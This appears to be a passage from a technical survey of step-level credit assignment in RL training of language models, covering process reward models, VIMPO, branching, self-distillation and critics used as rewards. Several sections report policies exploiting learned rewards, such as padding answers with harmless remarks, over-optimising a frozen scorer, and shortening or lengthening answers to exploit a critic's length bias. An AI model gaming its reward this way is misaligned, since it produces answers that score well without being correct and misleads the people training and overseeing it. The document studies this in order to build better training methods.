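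A single outcome score reveals little about any one turn. If all 64 turns must go right and each does so 98% of the time, the agent succeeds in 27% of episodes. If a different choice at one turn raises that turn's reliability to 99%, overall success rises by only 0.28 percentage points. Detecting this improvement at two standard errors takes about 400,000 episodes, split evenly between the two choices. With a pass or fail score for that turn alone, it would take about 2,400. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which can make a single turn matter even less.

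Hidden state adds a separate problem for estimating credit from old logs. Suppose every logged episode succeeded, and the agent restarted a server in half of them for a reason the log doesn't record. Perhaps each restart was necessary and would have done no harm in the other episodes. It's also possible that no restart was necessary and that restarting would have made the other episodes fail. Zhang uses a case like this to prove that the text, actions and scores may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Ordinary on-policy training avoids this problem because the policy samples its actions from the text alone, so it will sometimes restart the server and sometimes not in the same hidden situation. It still needs enough episodes for the difference to show in the scores.

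An accurate critic would be more useful in longer episodes, but it is also harder to train. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested PPO critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They sampled different actions from the same point, continued the episode several times after each, and checked whether the critic ranked the better action higher. The critic's rankings were most accurate near the end of an episode and close to chance far from the end. On the household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded 54.4% of the time after PPO and 72.8% after GRPO, so training with an ordinary critic can produce a worse agent than giving every step the same credit.

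## What other ways are there to give credit to individual steps?

Methods without a critic can get step-level credit from a separate judge, from the policy's own probabilities, or from extra sampling. If the credit is used as a baseline, errors in it only make the gradient noisier, but if it is used as a reward, they change what the model is trained to do. All the methods below except branching put their signal into the reward or the loss, so errors in it can push the model away from correct answers.

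### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of an answer. Lambert explains that training puts a label at the end of each step, often at a line break, and ignores all other tokens. The label marks the step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the network learns to predict it. In reinforcement learning, each step's credit is usually the sum of its own score and the scores of later steps.

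People wrote the first labels for individual steps, including about 800,000 that OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lambert points out that such a label marks whether a step is correct, not whether the answer is on the right track. A model rewarded for correct steps can therefore earn reward without making progress, for example by restating the question.

Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. It generates several continuations from each step and labels the step good if any of them reaches the right answer. The label is a rough estimate of the step's value, so a wrong step is labeled good if the model recovers from it in one of the samples. VinePPO samples in a similar way throughout training. A PRM needs the samples only once, but its labels then describe an older policy. *FreePRM* (2025) notes that human labels are accurate but expensive, while automatic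 ones take a lot of computation and can be noisy.

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) for R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, the policy learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM complicates the training pipeline. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers.

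Adding up step scores makes the exploitation worse. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to any harmless remark. Ten such remarks add 9 points to the total, far more than the 1 point for a correct final answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, which is designed to prevent this. PURE's credit depends on the lowest score among the remaining steps, so harmless remarks can't make up for a bad step.

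Newer PRMs write out an analysis of each step before judging it. In 2025, Khalifa and colleagues trained one of these generative judges, ThinkPRM, on 1% of OpenAI's step labels. It chose between finished solutions better than ordinary PRMs trained on all the labels. This is good evidence that generative judges need fewer labels, but it doesn't address DeepSeek's third objection, because the policy wasn't trained against the judge and so couldn't adapt to it. A judge that writes a paragraph about every step can also use as much compute as the policy.

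### Step scores from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows how to get step scores without any step labels. It trains a language model π_φ to tell right answers from wrong ones, and defines the score of an answer as

r(y) = β log(π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is a frozen reference model and β is a constant. Training adjusts π_φ until a high r predicts a correct answer. Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so is r, and each token's share can serve as its reward. With β = 1, if π_φ gives "68" a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 2/3, the token earns log 1.2, or about +0.18. If the probabilities for "58" are 0.2 and 1/3, that token earns −0.51.

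On MATH, these implicit PRMs outperformed a Math-Shepherd-style baseline with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them further.

PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this score in reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy generates a group of answers and the verifier grades them. The scoring model then takes a training step on the same grades. The advantage combines the token scores with the outcome reward, using a leave-one-out baseline. Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME needed 40% as many steps as RLOO to reach the same training reward, and that its final reward was 6.9% higher. When they froze the scoring model, the policy gradually over-optimised it.

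PRIME has no critic, but it trains a second language model for scoring alongside the policy and keeps a frozen reference model, so it saves little of the compute and memory a critic would need. The outcome labels constrain only an answer's total score. How that total is split between tokens depends on how the scoring model generalises, and nothing in training checks that the split is right.

*Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces RePro, which appends the reference answer at selected points in the reasoning and computes the probability the model assigns to it. A stretch of reasoning earns a reward if this probability rises, and more if it rises steadily. To limit the extra computation, RePro checks only segments that begin with a token the model predicted with high uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++.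 The steps with low rewards typically involved self-doubt or rechecking. RePro treats these steps as waste, but experiments with self-distillation suggest that hard problems need some of them.

### VIMPO: values from the policy's own probabilities

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, derive token-level values without a critic or a scoring model. They start with the policy that would be best if training maximised the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen reference. At each prefix s_t, this policy is

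π*(token | s_t) = π_ref(token | s_t) e^(V(s_{t+1})/β) / Z(s_t)

where s_{t+1} is the prefix after adding the token, V is the value under π*, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Take logarithms: β log(π*/π_ref) = V(s_{t+1}) − β log Z(s_t).
2. Average this over the tokens π* might choose. The average log-ratio is the KL divergence at that prefix, and the average next value is V(s_t), so β KL(s_t) = V(s_t) − β log Z(s_t).
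3. Subtract the second equation from the first, which removes Z:

β log(π*/π_ref) − β KL(s_t) = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Call the left-hand side g_t. It is the token's exact one-step advantage, and it contains only probabilities that the two models already provide. Given the value of the prompt, one can calculate every later value by adding up the g_t. At the last token, R replaces the next value, so over a whole answer

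g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T = R − V(prompt)

For example, suppose the reference gives "68" a probability of 2/3 and "58" a probability of 1/3, the values after them are 0.9 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy then gives "68" a probability of 0.83, and the value before the token is 0.83 × 0.9 ≈ 0.75. The log-ratios are 0.22 and −0.68, and the KL divergence is 0.07. Subtracting the divergence from each log-ratio gives +0.15 for "68" and −0.75 for "58", which equal the changes in value.

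Nobody knows π* during training, so VIMPO puts the current policy in its place and estimates V(prompt) with the group's mean reward, R̄. It then trains the policy to reduce

½(g₁ + … + g_T − (R − R̄))²

A second, PPO-style update uses each token's g_t as its advantage, after normalising over the batch.

The first part closely resembles the squared loss derived earlier for Kimi k1.5, and its first step is also REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. The token-level credit comes from the second update, and the justification for it holds only at the optimum. Before the optimum is reached, the loss constrains only the sum of the g_t. A token that has become more likely by accident also has a positive g_t, and the second update can make it more likely still.

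With the paper's β of 0.0005, the log-ratios minus their KL terms would have to add up to 1,000 to match a centred reward of 0.5. Answers had at most 4,096 tokens, so the policy probably stays far from satisfying the equation for much of training.

VIMPO still beat GRPO. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with eight answers per prompt:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
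|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 19.3% | 17.6% | 33.2% |
| VIMPO | 81.6% | 21.7% | 20.8% | 34.0% |

When the researchers flipped a quarter of the rewards at random, VIMPO led by an average of 3.7 points after 200 steps. Without the second update, VIMPO learned more slowly but stayed closer to the reference model. VIMPO needs a frozen reference model and the full next-token probabilities of both models, which takes a lot of computing resources for long answers. The researchers ran each setting only once and did not compare VIMPO with a well-tuned critic. They tuned its two extra coefficients but not the shared learning rate, so a lead of about two points is encouraging but not conclusive.

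### Comparing continuations from the same point

A more direct way to measure a step's effect is to return to the point just before it, try alternative steps and compare the results. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate if all branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. The estimate is relative to the alternatives, so a mediocre step can look good next to poor ones.

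The cost depends on where the branches start. Suppose an answer has ten equally long steps and the method samples four continuations from the prefix before each one. The continuations from the prompt are ten steps long, those from the next prefix nine, and so on, which makes 4 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 220 extra steps. With the original answer, that is 230. The table compares this with other designs:

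| Design | Steps generated | Finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10 | 1 |
| Four continuations before every step | 230 | 41 |
| Four continuations before every second step | 130 | 21 |
| Tree with four branches at the start and four more after step 5 | 100 | 16 |
| Sixteen separate answers | 160 | 16 |
| Tree with four branches at every step | 1,398,100 | 1,048,576 |

Branching at every step is impossible, but a tree with a few branching points takes less computation than generating the same number of separate answers, because the branches share their openings. The answers are less varied, however, since the 16 in the small tree have only four different first halves. Four continuations also give a rougher estimate than VinePPO's nine, with a standard error of 0.25 rather than 0.17 when the true value is 0.5.

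Segment methods save computation by branching only at selected points. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo et al., 2025) reports that the method's tree version beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH-500 with answers limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. As with VinePPO, the advantage may disappear when answers are much longer and each continuation takes more computation.

Giving credit to an agent's individual steps sometimes requires no extra sampling, because several attempts at a task may pass through the same situation, such as standing in the kitchen with an empty cupboard open. GiGPO, from Feng and colleagues (2025), groups the actions that different attempts took in the same situation and compares what followed. They reported gains over GRPO of more than 12% on household tasks and 9% on online shopping, with almost no extra computing time. The method has nothing to compare when situations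 never repeat, as in a long written proof. It can also wrongly group situations that look the same to the agent but differ in something it can't observe.

Branching isn't exact even without tools, because feeding the text back in doesn't perfectly restore the model's internal state and can add noise. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to see how much their results vary before crediting any difference to a step.

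### Self-distillation

A failed program often comes with an error message, which contains far more information than a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this information in a method called SDPO. The model first writes an answer. The same model then acts as a teacher. It receives the prompt together with feedback, which can be an error message or a correct answer from the same group, and computes new probabilities for the tokens of the original answer without writing a new one.

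Training reduces the KL divergence from the original predictions to the teacher's at every position. For a given token, this acts like an advantage of

log(π(token | prompt, feedback, prefix) / π(token | prompt, prefix))

In the multiplication example, suppose the teacher is shown a correct solution and gives "68" a probability of 0.95 and "58" a probability of 0.05. The advantages are then +0.35 for "68" and −1.90 for "58". The teacher and the student give similar probabilities to the opening "17 × 20 = 340", so the advantages there are close to zero. GRPO would penalise that opening in every wrong answer.

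SDPO needs one extra forward pass per answer and no extra sampling. It can also learn from a group in which every answer failed, if there is an error message. The teacher has to change slowly for training to remain stable, so SDPO averages the teacher's weights over time or mixes the teacher with the initial model.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. Some of this gain came from the feedback rather than from finer credit. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages across each answer's tokens, so that every token in an answer got the same credit, SDPO did worse but still beat GRPO.

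#### Why the objective changes

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but SDPO's loss contains no reward. It is smallest when the student's predictions match the teacher's, whether or not that makes the student more successful.

This can go wrong when the teacher has information that the student can't work out yet. Suppose the right answer is A for half the problems and B for the other half, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. The student can either check first, which always leads to the right answer, or guess. It checks with probability 0.5 and guesses each letter with probability 0.25, so it succeeds 75% of the time.

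Because the teacher has been shown the solution, it gives checking a probability of only 0.1, with 0.85 for the right letter and 0.05 for the wrong one. The student must use the same probabilities for both kinds of problem. The KL loss is lowest when these are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's predictions for the two kinds, which is 0.1 for checking and √(0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21 for each letter. After rescaling, the student checks only 20% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time. REINFORCE would have made checking more likely. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a similar explanation for failures in mathematics, in which the student learns an average of teachers that each saw a different solution.

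The privileged critics that Venkatraman and colleagues tested avoid this problem, but unlike the SDPO teacher, they can't use feedback on the answer being evaluated.

The change in objective would be harmless with a good enough teacher. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single prompt, distillation has the same gradient direction as the policy gradient if the teacher's probability for each answer is proportional to π(y)e^(R(y)/β). Such a teacher makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor, including those that involve checking. A model given one solution may instead give more probability to answers that resemble it.

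#### What happened in mathematics and on new problems

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer. When it was given a full solution, it used them 9 times, and its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Training the model on 800 of these short, correct answers lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training it on 800 correct answers that it had written without help lowered the score only to 51.0%. SDPO also lowered AIME accuracy, by about 40%, when the teacher was given full solutions, while GRPO raised it slightly.

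The coding results also turned out to be weaker than they looked. SDPO had trained on the same LiveCodeBench problems that it was tested on, although with half of the tests held back. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. They also measured how well each method's gradient agreed with a policy gradient on the test problems, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means a harmful one:

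| Model | Change on new problems, GRPO | Change on new problems, SDPO | Agreement, GRPO | Agreement, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points | 0.42 | 0.06 |

On the training problems, SDPO learned faster at first, as in the original result. But after about 160 steps, GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject also lowered its average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1.

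SDPO's gradients barely varied between random seeds, while GRPO's were very noisy. Self-distillation's gradients therefore have little noise but align poorly with the reference gradient, and larger batches can't correct their direction. The reference is GRPO's own gradient, and the measurements cover only the start of training, so the scores on new problems are stronger evidence.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested OPSD, a related method for mathematics. The teacher is given a reference solution and reasons at length, while the student answers without a separate reasoning phase. Training Qwen3-8B this way raised its average score from 19.3% to 33.1%. The score reached 44.6% when the teacher was not given the solution, so the student had mainly learned to reason at length. They did not study newer variants, including methods that keep GRPO's reward and use the teacher only to adjust the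 weight of each token.

### When a critic becomes the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li and colleagues trained a critic with ordinary PPO on 563,200 graded answers, froze it, and then used it in place of the verifier. In their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), the critic's prediction at the last token is the reward for the whole answer, and its earlier predictions are the baseline.

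Given a right and a wrong finished answer to the same problem, the critic scored the right one higher about 84% of the time. After only 256 tokens, it did little better than chance, although its scores already separated easy problems from hard ones.

The raw score also tended to be higher for shorter answers, even when comparing only correct or only incorrect answers to the same problem. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward in an early run, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. They then subtracted a correction for length from the score and tried several strengths of correction. The starting model scored 21.2% on the 2026 AIME, and PPO with a verifier peaked at 25.0%.

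| Strength of length correction | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The strongest correction gave the highest peak score and the lowest final score. By the end, almost every answer reached the length limit, and the result appeared 68 times per answer, up from about 2. The peak comes from one evaluation on 30 problems, so some of the 4-point lead over PPO may be luck, but the later fall in score is much larger than that lead.

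When a critic's score is used as a reward, it equals the true chance of success plus an error, and training raises the sum. At first, the easiest way to raise the score may be to raise the chance of success. Once that gets harder, the policy can gain more by moving towards answers that the critic overrates. Using a learned reward at every step adds more places where this can happen. The same critic is much safer as a baseline at λ = 1, where its errors only add noise.

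The critic's average score gave little sign of the decline, since it stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems. The decline did show up in accuracy on separate problems.

Li and colleagues' final version uses a cutoff to convert the corrected score to 1 or 0, so an answer above the cutoff gains nothing from a higher score. Three runs stayed stable for more than 300 steps. One of them averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, against 41.8% for PPO with the verifier. Each step took 28% less time because the critic was no longer being trained, but preparing the critic and the starting policy had taken 939 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the whole PPO run that followed.

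The cutoff slowed the exploitation but did not stop it. The critic accepted up to 1 percentage point more answers than the verifier would have at the start, and about 5 points more after 300 steps. When the verifier graded a random half of the answers, the gap ended at 1.3 points.
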